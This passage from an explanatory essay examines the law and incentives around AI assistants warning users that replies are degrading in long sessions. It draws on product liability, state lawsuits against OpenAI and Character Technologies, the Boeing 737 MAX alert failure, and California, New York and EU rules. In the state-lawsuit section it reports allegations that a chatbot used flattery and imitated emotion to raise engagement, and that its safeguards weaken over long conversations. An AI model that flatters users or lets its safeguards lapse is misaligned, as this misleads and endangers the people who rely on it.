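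Business customers may give AI companies a stronger reason to show warnings. An accounting firm that sends wrong payment reminders has to apologise to clients and redo the work, so it should be willing to pay more for an assistant that catches its own faults. This is an inference, as no figures seem to have been published on how much customers would pay. The evidence is clearer that users object to hidden faults, as AI researchers did when Claude Fable 5 came out.

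### The duty to warn

In American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a danger even if the product works as designed. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts consult, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

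The injured person must also show that the missing warning contributed to the injury. A company could reply that its permanent notice already tells users to check important answers. She could argue that this notice is too general because it doesn't mention that replies may get worse during a long session. Experiments in which general notices had little effect would support her, but the company could use the same experiments to argue that she would have ignored a better warning too.

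This duty probably wouldn't help the bookkeeper. American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so she would have to rely on her contract with the AI company. The law gives companies more reason to warn about a wrong drug dose, or about safeguards that weaken while a user is in distress.

Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims, including failure to warn, proceed as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the company should have given a warning.

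#### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments have since taken up the argument. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies in early 2026 was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026).

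PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists ten counts in Florida's complaint against OpenAI, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability for failure to warn. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* compares the case to the opioid litigation, in which drug companies were liable for how they marketed their products and for failing to warn of known risks.

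Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to increase engagement. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

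A secondary charge in the October suits is more relevant to reliability warnings. The states say OpenAI falsely described its product as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that they are suing under consumer protection laws. These laws are mainly about whether a company misled people, so a claim doesn't have to involve physical injury. The complaints mention poor tax advice, for example.

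If this argument succeeds, a company that advertises reliability while knowing that its replies get worse in long sessions could be liable. A warning at the right moment would give it some defence. OpenAI's 2025 statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations could help either side, because it shows that the company knew of the risk and disclosed it publicly, though a user in the middle of a chat is unlikely to have read it. The claims against OpenAI are allegations, and they don't establish that it had a duty to show a warning during a session.

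#### Is a warning an admission?

A company's lawyers might worry that a warning would be evidence of a defect. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 offers some protection. Under this rule, a claimant can't use a safety measure that the company introduced after an injury to prove that the product was defective or needed a warning. State courts, where the attorneys general have sued, have their own versions of the rule.

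The rule doesn't cover what a company knew before the injury. If a detector flagged a session and the application didn't warn the user, the detector's records could hurt the company in court. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to build a detector, or not to keep its records. No public evidence shows that an AI company has made that choice, but Adler's analysis of Allan Brooks's conversations shows how awkward such flags could be for a company.

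### The alert that didn't work on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's handling of a faulty cockpit alert on the 737 MAX is a well-documented case of how a manufacturer made choices about a warning. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, and an "AOA disagree" alert was supposed to appear if their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment but didn't work on most of the aircraft.

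The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020) traces the fault to a software fix. Boeing had told its supplier in November 2014 that the alert shouldn't depend on a separate angle-of-attack indicator, sold as an option. But in July 2015, the supplier fixed another bug by making the software check for the indicator before showing the alert. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing the side effect. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the first crash had the indicator.

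Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, 14 months before that crash. Its staff decided that the missing alert didn't make the aircraft unsafe and postponed the repair until a software update planned for 2020. They prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. In October 2017, one employee wrote to a colleague, "I still think we need a bulletin". In August 2018, Boeing gave the airline Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert.

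Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after a sensor gave false readings. By then, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert didn't work. The FAA approved a repair less than four months after the crash, so the planned three-year wait was not technically necessary.

A working alert might not have prevented the crash. Boeing and the FAA said the alert wasn't critical to safety, and it didn't tell pilots to take any particular action. But Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence made the crew less aware of their situation. The House committee added that a working alert could have revealed the faulty sensor on the aircraft's previous flight.

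The report documents that Boeing decided to delay the repair and failed to tell airlines, but it gives no evidence that Boeing deliberately broke the alert to sell the indicator. The clearest financial motive in the report concerns pilot training. AirInsight quotes a passage about a contract that would have obliged Boeing to discount each Southwest Airlines aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA had required simulator training.

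An AI company could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose an update to the model stops a detector from working. The chat looks normal, few users complain about a warning they never saw, and it seems convenient to fix the detector in the next planned release. In the meantime, people who know about the warning system may take the lack of warnings as a sign that the assistant is reliable. The company should tell them at once that the warnings aren't working.

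Boeing also had an obligation that AI companies lack. The safety rules hadn't required the alert, but once the FAA had approved a design that included it, every aircraft needed a working one. AI assistants have no such approved design, but a company that advertised warnings it knew weren't working might face a claim under consumer protection law.

### What the law requires now

California and New York require recurring notices in companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner. Under California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, companies must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's law requires companies to tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours after that.

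These notices depend on elapsed time, so they would be the same even if every reply were perfect. The bookkeeper's session would probably last less than three hours. SB 243 might not cover her assistant anyway, since it excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

The European Union's AI Act covers accuracy in more detail, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. *Article 13*, published by the European Commission, requires the instructions for these systems to state the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. If a provider knew that its recruitment assistant became less accurate over a long session, it would probably have to say so in the instructions.

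But those instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A recruiter might never see them, and they wouldn't change when a particular session went wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and to remain aware of automation bias. A live warning could help with both, but the article doesn't require one, and a provider might try to comply with training materials instead. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

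The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the amendments, gives the new dates.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from | Requires a reliability warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Reminders for known minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | 1 January 2026 | No |
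| New York companion law | Notices that the user isn't talking to a human | 5 November 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions on expected accuracy and what affects it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products | No, but known session effects may belong in the instructions |
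| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Means for human overseers to notice faults and remain aware of automation bias | Same dates as Article 13 | No, but a warning could help a provider comply |

### What could change the incentives?

A shared standard would reduce the disadvantage of being the first company to admit faults, because users couldn't avoid warnings by switching to a rival. Hospitals and airlines already work under outside rules on alarms. A standard for assistants would have to define degradation and specify what the application shows when its detector isn't working. If it required only that a warning system exist, a company could set the threshold so high that users never saw a warning.

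Companies should therefore publish both their false-alarm rates and their miss rates, because a system that never warns has no false alarms but misses every fault. Publishing precision alone would also be misleading, though less obviously, because the same detector can have a precision of 32% with one assistant and 79% with a worse one whose replies are degraded more often.

Outside testers could make the figures comparable by giving every assistant the same tasks and having people mark the faulty replies. With 2,000 turns, 100 of them faulty, they could measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point, but a catch rate of 80% only to within about eight points, because so few turns would be faulty. The testers would also need to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, or companies could tune their detectors to the test.

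Testing could also correct the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. A benchmark could include requests late in a session, deduct points for mistakes, and give credit for a warning that named the right fault. Companies would then have a reason to improve their warnings before any law required it. But Kalai and colleagues cite a review that found benchmarks for made-up answers had difficulty gaining acceptance, and they recommend changing the scoring of benchmarks that companies already use.

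Large customers could act sooner than standards bodies or legislators. A government department or an accounting firm could refuse to buy an assistant unless the AI company disclosed its error rates, allowed outside tests, and promised to report a broken detector within a day or so. The buyer could also ask to see the warning logs, with safeguards for its employees' privacy.

Procurement rules work only if the buyer has bargaining power and knows what to ask for. A bookkeeper who pays for her own subscription has little bargaining power and little idea what to ask for. She would benefit if the company decided it was simpler to give all its customers the same warnings, but the company might equally sell the warnings to businesses as an extra, as Boeing did with its angle-of-attack indicator.
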